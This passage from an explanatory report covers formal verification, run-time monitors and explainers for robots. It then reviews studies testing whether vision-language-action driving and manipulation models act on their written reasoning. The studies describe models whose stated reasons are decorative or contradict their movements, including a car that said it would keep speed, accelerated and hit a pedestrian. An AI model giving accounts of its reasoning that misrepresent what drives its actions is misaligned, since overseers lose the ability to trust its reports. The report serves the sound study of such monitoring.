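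*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes an emergency landing example that seems to come from the same work. The policy ranks damage to property as the least serious violation, then damage to the aircraft, then harm to animals, with harm to people as the most serious. The aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

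The researchers in these examples wrote the ranking themselves, but Webster and colleagues took their requirements from a public rulebook, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes how they translated requirements for human pilots into formal properties, then used AJPF to verify that the decisions of an agent replacing the pilot in an uncrewed aircraft always complied. A maker has less room to choose a convenient specification when the rules already exist, although somebody still has to translate them into logic.

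### Rules that contradict one another

The two rules in state 8 conflicted because both applied at once. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2018) presents a fast way to find such conflicts. In its system, each rule sets a variable to true or false when the rule's guard condition holds. All the rules whose guards hold take effect together, and the process repeats. A set of rules is inconsistent if two of them set the same variable to opposite values at the same step. Under the strict definition, it is also inconsistent if a rule reverses a value that the robot started with or had already worked out.

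A conflict can take more than one step to appear. Take these two rules:

a → ¬b and c

¬b → ¬c

Suppose a is true, while b and c are unknown. At the first step, only the first rule applies, and it makes b false and c true. At the second step, the first rule again makes c true, but the second rule now makes it false.

The software finds conflicts by checking, for each pair of rules that set the same variable to opposite values, whether the robot could reach a state in which both guards hold. If so, the software can produce a shortest sequence of steps to that state, which helps the programmer see what went wrong.

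Qu and Veres illustrate this with a household robot that detects something that may be a glass rolling across a table or only a moving patch of light. If the robot's beliefs include both possibilities, doing nothing breaks one of its goals and reaching out makes its reasoning inconsistent. They suggest that the robot respond to the inconsistency by collecting more sensor data. They also show how two extra rules could make its reasoning loop. The robot decides to stop the glass, concludes that the glass will not break, and infers that it need not stop the glass. It then concludes that the glass will break and decides to stop it again. They call a set of rules stable if the reasoning eventually settles.

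They measured the speed of their checks on ten artificial sets of rules with between 64 and 352 variables. The largest had about 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ reachable states. Checking its consistency took less than 0.001 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds when they used general temporal formulas. Checking its stability took 0.022 seconds, compared with 73 seconds. The software stored the states in binary decision diagrams, graphs that can represent a very large set of states compactly, instead of listing them one by one.

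These times can't be compared fairly with the much longer 79 minutes AJPF needed for 16,609 states, because AJPF had to execute a complete program, while the artificial rules formed long, regular chains. Passing a consistency check also shows little, since a robot whose only rule was "move fast" would pass for lack of any conflicting rule.

### From beliefs to the world

In the care-home collision, the software did not recognise the walking frame as an obstacle. Suppose engineers had proved "always, if the robot believes that an obstacle stands in its path, it does not intend to drive on." The collision would not have contradicted the proof, because the robot never had that belief.

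In the satellite paper, Dennis and colleagues accept this limit and argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a robot together with the real world. They propose a proof in parts. Engineers check the agent program, state what the other parts must do, and combine the statements by ordinary deduction. For the corridor, the argument would have three premises:

1. □(near → B near): the robot detects every person who is near.
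2. □(B near → ¬I fast): the agent never intends to move fast when it believes that a person is near.
3. □(¬I fast → ¬fast): the motors never drive the robot fast unless the agent intends it.

Together the premises imply □(near → ¬fast), a claim about the robot's real movement. AJPF can establish only the second premise, so the first and third need other evidence.

Dennis and colleagues used this kind of deduction to show that the search robot will eventually find the buried person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. The proof needs the last condition because the robot could keep missing a person who moved around. The researchers then added a second robot that lifted rubble. They checked the two programs separately, which usually takes much less computation than searching every joint state of both. Assuming that messages between the robots always arrived, they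 deduced that if the searcher believed it had found someone, the lifter would eventually believe that the person was free.

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a robot's movement as well. Luckcuck cites work by Mitsch and colleagues, who built a mathematical model of a ground rover and its surroundings and proved that the rover would keep a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles. Their software completed 85% of the proof steps automatically. The proof concerns positions and distances rather than beliefs, and it applies to a real rover only as far as the model is accurate.

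The first premise is the hardest to support when a neural network detects people. Tests might show that the network finds 99 people in every 100, but the premise is true only if it finds every person. Dennis and colleagues suggest combining model checking with probabilities, which would give an estimate of reliability instead of a guarantee. If a network also chooses the robot's movements, there may be no readable program to check.

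### When the specification is wrong

A program can also meet its specification and still do something nobody wanted. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that did not evacuate its occupants from a fire at night. Its software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one.

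The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating therefore had a total value of 9. But the principle forbade this plan because people needed the lights to see their way out, which made the lights a slightly bad means to a very good end.

The software had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that approval from the people affected does not guarantee a good specification, because many of them would have missed this consequence too. The developers could not agree on how to fix the specification, though they now lean towards treating the electricity use as a separate result of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means of escape.

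Their remedy is to check concrete situations as well as general principles. For example, they tried to verify that the smart home would choose to evacuate whenever there was a fire, regardless of the time of day or anything else. Few people can foresee everything that follows from a formal version of double effect, but once someone has thought of a situation like the fire, almost anyone can judge whether the requirement for it is right.

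Even the position of a bracket can change what a proof establishes. The consequence-engine paper prints its property about rescue in a form equivalent to

□(B danger ∧ B path) → □¬B fallen

where ∧ means "and". Read strictly, the first "always" covers only the condition, so the property applies only if the person is in danger at every moment of the run. Nobody in the grid is in danger at the start, so a robot that rescued no one would satisfy it. Dennis and colleagues probably meant "always" to cover the whole statement, but an investigator who relies on a proof should read the exact formula as well as its description in words.

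### Monitors at run time

Engineers can also turn a formal property into a monitor, a small program that checks the robot's behaviour against the property as the robot runs. If the robot violates the property, the monitor can record the failure, alert someone or prevent the action. A monitor for the corridor robot could read the belief "a person is near" and the wheel speed, and brake if the speed was too high. Monitors suit "always" requirements because a single violation is enough to break them. They cannot show that an "eventually" requirement has failed, since the robot might still meet it later, so engineers have to add a deadline.

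Luckcuck values monitors mainly because they can check the assumptions behind an earlier proof. In one example he cites, researchers used a model checker to verify that a self-driving vehicle would keep a safe distance from others in a modelled environment. On the road, a monitor checked for situations outside the model, such as another vehicle already being too close, and put the vehicle into a safe-stop mode if it detected one. Such responses need checking too, since the Cruise taxi was carrying out a planned response when it dragged the pedestrian.

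A monitor that reads only the robot's beliefs will repeat any errors in them. If the camera network misses a resident, the corridor monitor will not trigger the brakes, so it needs a separate source of data, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper. The same problem affects Luckcuck's proposal to pair each learned component with a governor, a program that keeps the component's output within safe limits. A governor can easily cap a speed, but it cannot detect from the output "no person" that somebody is there.

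Monitors can also process the log of an earlier run, so investigators could use them to check a data recorder's contents against the specification, but only at the moments the recorder sampled.

### Explanations from the program that engineers checked

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes using the same agent for both proof and explanation. A belief-desire-intention agent makes the robot's high-level decisions, while neural networks handle narrower jobs such as recognising objects. All information passes through, or is copied to, a "Central Executive" that contains the agent and an explainer. The explainer therefore has access to the sensor readings, the beliefs the agent formed from them and the plan it chose.

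Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. An operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B. The explainer finds the belief that an obstacle lay on the way to B, and could show the operator an image of the obstacle to check. An inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The explainer has the agent evaluate an instruction to go there without carrying it out, and reports that X is too close to a storage drum. This lets the inspector test a safety rule without risking the robot or the drum.

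Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built this design, and the agent would need changes before it could try out instructions in this way. Proofs about the agent would not automatically cover the explainer. The design lets the explainer vary the level of detail with the listener's role, so its answers to residents could leave out the maker's technical choices.

Engineers can prove some properties of a robot's reports. In the satellite study, Dennis and colleagues checked whether a satellite's messages to the coordinating agent matched its beliefs. Using AJPF, they proved that a satellite reported holding its position only if it believed it was in the position it had received. The check covered 472 states and took 3 minutes 15 seconds. They also proved that, if planning and movement succeeded, the satellite would eventually believe it had sent the report, which rules out silence under those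 conditions.

A similar proof for the care robot could show that it never says "a resident blocked the way" without the corresponding belief, but not that its choice of facts was neutral. The swap test for neutrality compares two runs that differ only in who set the clearance, while each formula above describes a single run. Engineers could get around this by running two copies of the explainer side by side as a single program, with the maker named in one and the care home in the other, and checking that the copies always either both mention the clearance or both omit it. None of the studies above tried this. The explainer would also have to follow readable rules, because AJPF could not search the possible answers of a language model.

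## Testing whether a learned robot acts on the reasons it writes

A learned policy has no readable rules for a model checker to search. But if it writes its reasons before it moves, engineers can edit the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the movement changes.

### How the text reaches the motors

*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design called embodied chain of thought. At each step, the model receives a camera image and an instruction. It restates the task, writes a plan, names the current subtask, writes a short movement command and lists the objects it can see before it outputs an action. It generates all of this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it.

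The text can take hundreds of tokens and the action only about seven, so the robot spends most of its time writing. In Duan and colleagues' simulated tests, the original model needed about five seconds per step. They cut this to 0.7 seconds by reusing stored text and updating it in the background while the robot kept moving. The latest text in such a robot's log might not be the text it used for its latest movement, so an investigator would need to know which version it had used.

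DeepThinkVLA warns that written reasoning can be "decorative". Its model also writes before the robot moves, producing a few sentences and then ten small movements at once. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. After carrying out all ten movements, the robot takes a new image and writes new text.

The model calculates the movement from the text it writes, the images and the instruction. The images can therefore affect the movement both directly and by influencing what the model writes.

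### Carrying a decision or accompanying it

Suppose the care robot has a policy of this kind. It writes "A trolley blocks the right, so pass on the left" and goes left. The text may have caused the robot to go left, in which case different text would have sent it somewhere else. Or the network may have produced that action directly from the image, without relying on the text. In both cases, the log would look the same and the sentence would be true.

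Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state a strict version of the first possibility. If z is the last statement that the model writes before it moves, such as "turn right", o is what the model observes and a is the movement, then for any replacement z′

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

The "do" marks an intervention, in which engineers overwrite the statement instead of waiting for the model to write a different one. The right-hand side omits the observation o because, once the text is fixed, the image should make no difference. If engineers change "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the image favours staying in the lane.

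It is reasonable to require that when the text changes, the robot arm's movement changes in the same respect. If the text names a different object, for example, the arm should reach for that object. Requiring the text alone to determine the movement would be too strict. "Pick up the bowl" does not give the bowl's position to the nearest centimetre, so the arm has to keep using the image.

Foutter and colleagues also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which is reasoning that improves performance. Training on written reasons might improve a model's driving even if the reasons it writes on the road don't affect what it does. Their remedy is a learned critic that scores whether the scene, the text and the movement are consistent, which is a different kind of check from editing the text.

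Researchers developed the editing tests on language models. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), altered a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models a cue that could affect the answer and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. A multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same, but a robot's path can shift by a centimetre or by ten metres, so anyone who adapts these tests to robots has to decide how large a shift counts.

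Duan and colleagues measured the shift by making the model act after each stage of its writing and adding up the differences between that action and the one it chose after finishing the text. A large difference suggests that the missing text mattered. But the action changed notably little when the model had to act with no text at all. They attribute this to the model's origins in OpenVLA, which acts without writing. Some of the larger differences may therefore come from interrupting the model at an unfamiliar point rather than from the missing text.

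### Swapping the name of an object

A stronger test replaces the robot's written reasoning with other text that makes sense. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen scene. The scene never changes, but the robot can have any of ten goals, such as turning on the stove, opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle on a rack. The image doesn't show which goal it has, so the robot can only learn this from language.

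The researchers wrote a program that replaces each object's name with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They could apply the swap to the instruction, to the robot's written reasoning or to both, and they ran 600 episodes under each of four conditions.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
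| Correct | The model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | The model's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | What the model writes when it has the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The main test compares the last two rows, in which the robot received the same false instruction and started from the same positions. In the 11.5% condition, it reasoned from the false instruction, so its text was wrong too. In the 59.3% condition, the researchers ran the model separately on the current image with the correct instruction, kept the text and discarded the movements. They then gave the model that text and the false instruction, and it computed new movements. They repeated this every time the robot stopped to write.

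The correct instruction could therefore affect the movements only through the text. Replacing the text raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8), with gains on all ten tasks. It should have made no difference if the text merely restated what the camera showed. If the new text had no effect and success on each task were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is also the p-value that Trinh and colleagues report.

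The improvement varied a great deal between tasks. Success rose from 3.3% to 90% on the stove task, but only from zero to 10% at putting the wine bottle on the rack. The robot managed the wine bottle task 91.7% of the time when both texts were correct.

### The forecast that failed

Before running the condition with the correct text and the false instruction, Trinh and colleagues recorded their hypothesis that the written reasoning, rather than the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. They therefore expected correct text to make up for nearly all the harm from a false instruction, leaving success only 5 to 15 points below normal. Success was actually 38 points below normal.

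The false instruction lowered performance by 85.8 points when the robot reasoned from it, and the correct text recovered 47.8 of those points, or about 56%. Without that forecast, a reader might have concluded that the text accounted for nearly all of the drop, because all ten tasks improved and the p-value was as low as a test on ten tasks can give. The researchers had also decided in advance which results would count against their hypothesis, and the remaining 38-point drop fell in that range.

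When the instruction was correct but the text was swapped, the robot still succeeded in 76.5% of episodes. This supports the same conclusion, because naming the wrong object should have ruined most episodes if the text alone had determined the target. Either the instruction also influenced the movements directly, or the robot often ignored names that made no sense. Five episodes that the researchers watched, in which the task was to turn on the stove, suggest the second explanation. When the text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two episodes, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table (one text read "Turn the knob on the cream cheese"), and the robot went for the cream cheese.

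The experiment does not separate several possible causes of the 38-point gap. The false instruction may have acted directly on the movements, or the contradiction between the two texts may have disrupted the model's output. The method of inserting text may also have contributed, because it accidentally doubled the markers around the reasoning. The researchers checked this at a single moment by inserting the model's own text, which changed the first movement slightly, but they did not measure the effect on success. The extra markers contain no information about the stove or the wine bottle, so they cannot explain why the robot went back to the right goal, but they could have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

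The researchers also did not test a false instruction with no text at all, so the improvement combines the effects of removing wrong text and supplying correct text.

Correcting the text can also help when the instruction is right. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced embodied chain of thought. When Zawalski's team rewrote their robot's reasoning based on human feedback, success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

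### Better reasons, same movements

In a second study of DeepThinkVLA, *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the model's reasoning while the model was writing it and found that its performance barely changed. This result initially seems to contradict the first study.

A separate model learned to estimate, from the image and the unfinished text, the chance that the finished text would be correct. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the software favoured whichever of the ten most likely next tokens raised it. The robot's policy stayed the same. This is a gentler intervention than swapping names, since every token in the resulting text is still one that was likely under the policy.

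The corrections made the robot's written reasoning more accurate. Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged the reasoning against the images the robot had received. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the robot's success rate stayed about the same over 1,509 simulated episodes with altered lighting, textures and distracting objects. In one example, the robot wrote that it had grasped the cream cheese when it had not. Correcting the sentence hardly changed the robot's next ten movements.

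The two results are compatible if the text matters mainly when it contains information the model cannot get elsewhere. In the name-swapping experiment, only the inserted text identified the right goal. In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, the instruction was correct and a camera on the robot's wrist could show whether the gripper held anything. The model may have written "grasping the cream cheese" but moved according to what the camera showed. A sentence like that is poor evidence of what the robot was acting on, even though other sentences from the same model affect its movements.

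The researchers applied the same method to Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, and this time the movements improved. In one scene, the car was approaching a junction to turn left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight on was green. When the researchers substituted text that mentioned the arrow and said the car should stop, the model planned to slow to a stop. The average distance between its planned path and the path a human driver had taken fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres (taking the best of six attempts in each case).

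On held-out scenes, the corrections raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. In simulated driving, they reduced the collision rate by 30.4% on 300 difficult clips, which the researchers chose because the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path in them. A second attempt at clips chosen for a bad first attempt would probably go somewhat better even without correction. However, the method also did better on these clips than a rival that generated four texts and used the best one, and the rival would have had the same advantage.

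### Editing the reasons of driving models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, makes a broader comparison by testing four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The two Alpamayo models have the same architecture, but Alpamayo-1.5 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results.

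The models differ in how their text reaches the planner. AutoVLA writes its reasons and then continues in the same sequence with tokens that stand for movements. The Alpamayo models pass information from the network that wrote the text to a separate module that draws the path. ORION's planner receives a numerical summary instead of the words. The researchers had to leave out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner does not use the reasoning at all. A passenger reading OmniDrive's text would have no way of knowing that it plays no part in the movement.

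For each scene, the researchers let the model write its reasons and draw a path. They then changed the text in one of five ways and had the model draw the path again from the same images.

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" round a truck on the right to "nudge right" round a truck on the left.
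- Negate: use a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the way is clear.
- Swap: insert a decision from another scene.

A change in the path would not by itself show that the meaning of the text mattered, because any change of wording might disturb the network. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text. If a(T) is the path after edit T, a(P) the path after the paraphrase, a(0) the original path and D the distance between two paths, the effect of the edit in one scene is

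Δ(T) = D(a(T), a(0)) − D(a(P), a(0))

Suppose changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves the path by 0.9 metres, and paraphrasing "nudge left" moves it by 0.3. The effect is then 0.6 metres, the shift beyond what rewording alone produces. An effect near zero means that the edit moved the path about as much as a paraphrase did, so the path may still have moved.

The distance D is the average gap between matching points on the two paths. The researchers ran each test three times with different random settings and averaged the effects. For scale, they also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked out its cameras. All figures in the table are in metres.

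| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

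The change in meaning with the largest effect was giving Alpamayo-1.5 a mistaken decision, which moved its path by 0.639 metres. Blanking its cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so the mistaken decision had about 19% as large an effect.

Manalu and colleagues take this as a sign that the text and the driving are only weakly connected. But the percentage is hard to interpret because it doesn't account for how far the car should have moved. A driver who follows the new text and nudges right instead of left round a truck may end up only a metre or so from the original path. A blind model may stray much farther, because its input is unlike anything in ordinary driving. The 19% would be more informative if the denominator were the shift that the new text called for. The measure also ignores direction, so a car that swerved left when given the text "nudge right" would score as highly as one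 that moved equally far right.

Comparisons within each row are more useful. Removing the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than replacing it with the opposite decision did. Averaged over the two models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by 15.65% of the camera effect, against 3.26% for the three edits that changed its meaning. These models seem to need something where the reasons go, but its meaning makes little difference.

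Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Deleting its text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it, while all three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. So the car didn't need the text to follow its usual path, but false text could still change that path. A test that only deleted the reasoning would have missed this influence, just as removing the resident from the corridor would not show whether the resident was a second reason to turn, sufficient by itself.

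The researchers also edited the images to erase an object that the model had named as important, such as a stopped truck, then had the model write new reasons and draw a new path. The new text never treated the erased object as still present, so it did respond to the scene. But the path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right with the original image and left with the edited one, but drew almost the same path both times.

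### Where the car ends up

Manalu and colleagues then compared stated and actual directions without any editing. For every scene in which a model wrote that it would go left or right, they checked which side its path ended on. On DriveLM, AutoVLA ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, or 93%. On the other dataset, Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, or 46%, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, or 49%.

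These figures seem to reverse the ranking from the editing tests. AutoVLA's text described the car's direction well but hardly controlled it, while Alpamayo-1.5's text influenced the path but apparently did not reliably indicate which way the car would go.

AutoVLA's results make sense if its text and its path have a common cause. The model receives a driving instruction along with the images. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without using the text to plan the path. The text and path would then usually agree, but editing the text would have little effect on the path. A match between written reasons and movement, even in 187 of 202 cases, therefore does not show that the reasons affected the movement.

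Alpamayo-1.5 may act on its statements more often than its low figure suggests. Several of the model's statements that the researchers quote are about nudges, small sideways movements around something in the lane. A car that nudges right to avoid a truck and then returns to the middle of its lane has done what it said. But its path ends about where it would have without the truck, and a slight bend in the road could put that endpoint to the left or right.

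The results fit this explanation fairly well. The side of the endpoint matched the text in 71 of the 155 scenes. If the two were unrelated, about half would match by chance, and any number from 65 to 90 would be unsurprising. The median endpoints for "left" and "right" statements were only 0.01 metres apart, as expected if most of the cars had returned to their lanes. For AutoVLA the gap was 7.06 metres, so many of its statements probably concerned turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good guide to the direction.

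The same numbers would appear if the car never nudged at all. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to measure how far the car moved sideways relative to its lane while passing the obstacle, and report nudges separately from turns, which they don't do. Their example of a car that changed its stated direction and kept almost the same path suggests that some of the mismatches are real, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. Without the sideways measurement, 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that the model contradicts itself.

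Karnik and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at braking. They checked whether the car's speed fell within a second after statements such as "slow down" and "yield". A car that slows and then speeds up again still passes this test. They found that Alpamayo-1.5 generally changed its driving to match the corrected text. The text may affect the car's speed more than its position in the lane, which would reconcile the two studies, though neither compares the two effects directly.

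### Driving well without reasons or cameras

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples, each with camera images, written reasons and the path a human driver took. They also supplied what they call priors: the car's current speed and other motion, its recent path and its navigation goal. They trained versions of the same model with different parts missing and scored each version's plans over three seconds.

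| What the model had in training and testing | Plan compared with the human's | Simulated drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, priors and written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Cameras and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Cameras and written reasons | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Both scores have a maximum of 100. Leaving out the reasons, or both the reasons and the camera input, made no meaningful difference, but leaving out the priors lowered the scores substantially. Song and colleagues conclude that the model plans from the priors and that the reasons are a by-product.

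The comparison between the first two rows shows only that learning to write reasons did not improve the driving. A model could rely on its reasons and still do exactly as well as another that had learned to drive without them. Finding out whether the trained model used its text requires changing the text while the model is running.

Song and colleagues also ran such a test, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking one. They replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another driving situation. The scores fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 and from 92.38 to 92.17. If the car had followed the new decisions, its scores should have fallen much further. Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene also made almost no difference, so the model was ignoring the images as well as its own reasoning.

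In another test, the researchers mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. The model had received extra reinforcement learning. In every output they inspected, it gave correct reasons, based on the images, for going one way but planned a path that went the other way.

The test itself may have encouraged this. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues as it was, so its speed and recent path are enough to predict nearly everything. A model scored 92 with no cameras, which shows that the benchmark seldom requires looking at the road. The result is good evidence that training on such data can produce reasons that have no effect, but it is weaker evidence about a model that faces situations where the recent past is a poor guide.

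### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where else each model could find what the text contained.

| Edit to the text | Other sources of the same information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues: correct object name, false instruction | None | Success rose from 11.5% to 59.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues: wrong object name, correct instruction | The instruction | Success fell from 97.3% to 76.5% |
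| Karnik and colleagues: corrected claims about the robot's grip | Cameras | Success hardly changed |
| Song and colleagues: decision from another situation | Speed, recent path and navigation goal | Scores fell by about 0.2 |

Data from other LIBERO scenes support this explanation. When Trinh and colleagues swapped object names in the reasoning but left the instruction correct, success fell by 19.3 points in an earlier run of LIBERO-Goal. It fell by 6.2 points when every task was to put a bowl on a plate, and by 4.7 and 3.2 points in two collections where nearly every scene had its own task. A model trained on those scenes can largely infer its task from the picture, so it needs the text less.

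Training probably accounts for some of the rest. In the KAIST study, Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, while Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the mistaken decision. The main difference between them is the reinforcement learning, and according to Foutter and colleagues, the Alpamayo training encouraged agreement between the text and the movement. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but their model went on planning from its priors. They rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct output format, all of which a model can produce without using its reasons.

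The form of the output may also matter. When Lin and colleagues gave their model false reasoning, the effect on its navigation decisions was much larger than that of any edit in the driving studies above. Their model had to name a decision, which the reasoning nearly spells out, while a driving path consists of many exact positions, most of which written reasoning doesn't specify.

For the care robot, these results suggest testing each kind of statement separately. If it writes "The resident needs room, so pass on the left", the engineers could change "left" to "right" and measure the robot's position as it passes the trolley, rather than where it stops. They could reword the sentence to see how much any change of wording changes the robot's path. They could also keep "left" but change the stated reason from the resident to a wet floor. If the robot still leaves the same gap, "left" may be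 steering it while the stated reason has no effect.

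## Checking stated reasons against the scene and the movement

To edit a robot's written reasoning, engineers need the model, the original images and a way to run them again. An investigator with only the log can still compare its parts. Suppose the care robot wrote, "A trolley blocks the right and the left is clear, so pass on the left," and then went left. The investigator can check whether the camera images show a trolley on the right and a clear left side, whether passing on the left follows from those claims, and whether the robot passed on the left. The text fails the first check, because the walking frame stood on the left, but it passes the other two.

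This check is weaker than an editing test because text can match a movement that it hardly affects, as AutoVLA's results in the KAIST study suggested. But the check takes much less computation, so engineers can apply it to every movement, during training or while the robot runs.

### Comparing the words with the path

The simplest check uses a fixed rule. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) sorts each planned path of a simulated car into one of four classes by its speed over the next three seconds. A final speed below 0.5 metres per second counts as stopping. Otherwise, a change of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing or accelerating, and anything smaller counts as keeping speed. The paper's "say-do gap" is the share of moments at which the path's class differs from the model's stated decision. No language model judges the path, so anyone who applies the rule to the same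 path gets the same class.

By this rule, the driving model MindDrive contradicted itself 83.5% of the time. Choosing its statements at random from the four classes would have given 75%. The rate was 19.8% when the researchers considered only whether the car was yielding (stopping or slowing), so many of the mismatches seem to concern finer distinctions, such as keeping speed versus accelerating. Those distinctions can still matter. In one scene, MindDrive repeatedly stated that it would maintain a slow or moderate speed, but it planned to accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian.

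When the text and the path conflict, the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues used recorded drives, so they could compare both with what an expert driver did. The text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the path in 13%.

Sideways movements are harder to classify. *WorkDrive* (2026) rewards a model during training when the manoeuvre it declares matches the direction of its path, which the software works out from the path's average curvature. A nudge and the return to the lane bend the path in opposite directions, so the average curvature could be close to zero and give little sign of the manoeuvre. The path's endpoint may have been similarly uninformative in the KAIST study.

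In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) measure the car's path against the lane. In one of their examples, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left round a bin. The road bent right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved left as the model had written, from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left.

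The researchers collected 150 texts and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 and first judged the texts separately from the paths. They rejected 50 texts, of which 43 made a claim that the images did not support, and some proposed an unsafe manoeuvre or did not make sense. This step matters because this run-time monitor takes its requirement from the model rather than from engineers, as a monitor based on a formal property would. If the model writes "nudge left" when a car is coming the other way, a monitor that enforces agreement between text and path will approve the collision course.

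Of the remaining 100 texts, 74 matched their paths, well above the 46% in the KAIST study. The samples and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result supports the suspicion that judging nudges by their endpoints made Alpamayo-1.5 look more inconsistent than it was. One person supplied most of the labels. A second person agreed on consistency in all ten of the ordinary cases that both labelled independently, but in only 14 of 18 from a harder set.

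Yu and colleagues then had language models make the same judgement. Given only the path's coordinates and speeds, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. When it was also given measurements relative to the lane, it caught 21 and raised 4 false alarms. Some of the remaining errors involved other vehicles. A model cannot tell whether the car will "keep distance" from the one in front without knowing the size of the gap.

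Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Even a perfect consistency monitor would miss those two unsafe paths.

### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

A robot can also run the comparison before it moves. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated arm. Its model writes a list of steps, notes which it has finished and names the next, such as "pick up the soup". On familiar tasks, the written plans were largely reliable. Most failures came from the movements, as when the robot wrote "soup" but grasped the cream cheese.

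In their method, the model writes the next step and then generates ten candidate movement sequences. Copies of the simulator run each candidate to its end. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, then compares the final scene with the first image of the episode and the written step, and outputs yes or no. The robot carries out the first sequence that receives a yes.

The researchers ran each task 50 times. These are the average success rates of the model with the largest training set:

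| Test | Tasks | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 10 | 91% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 10 | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 10 | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 10 | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 10 | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned steps | 13 | 38% | 53% |

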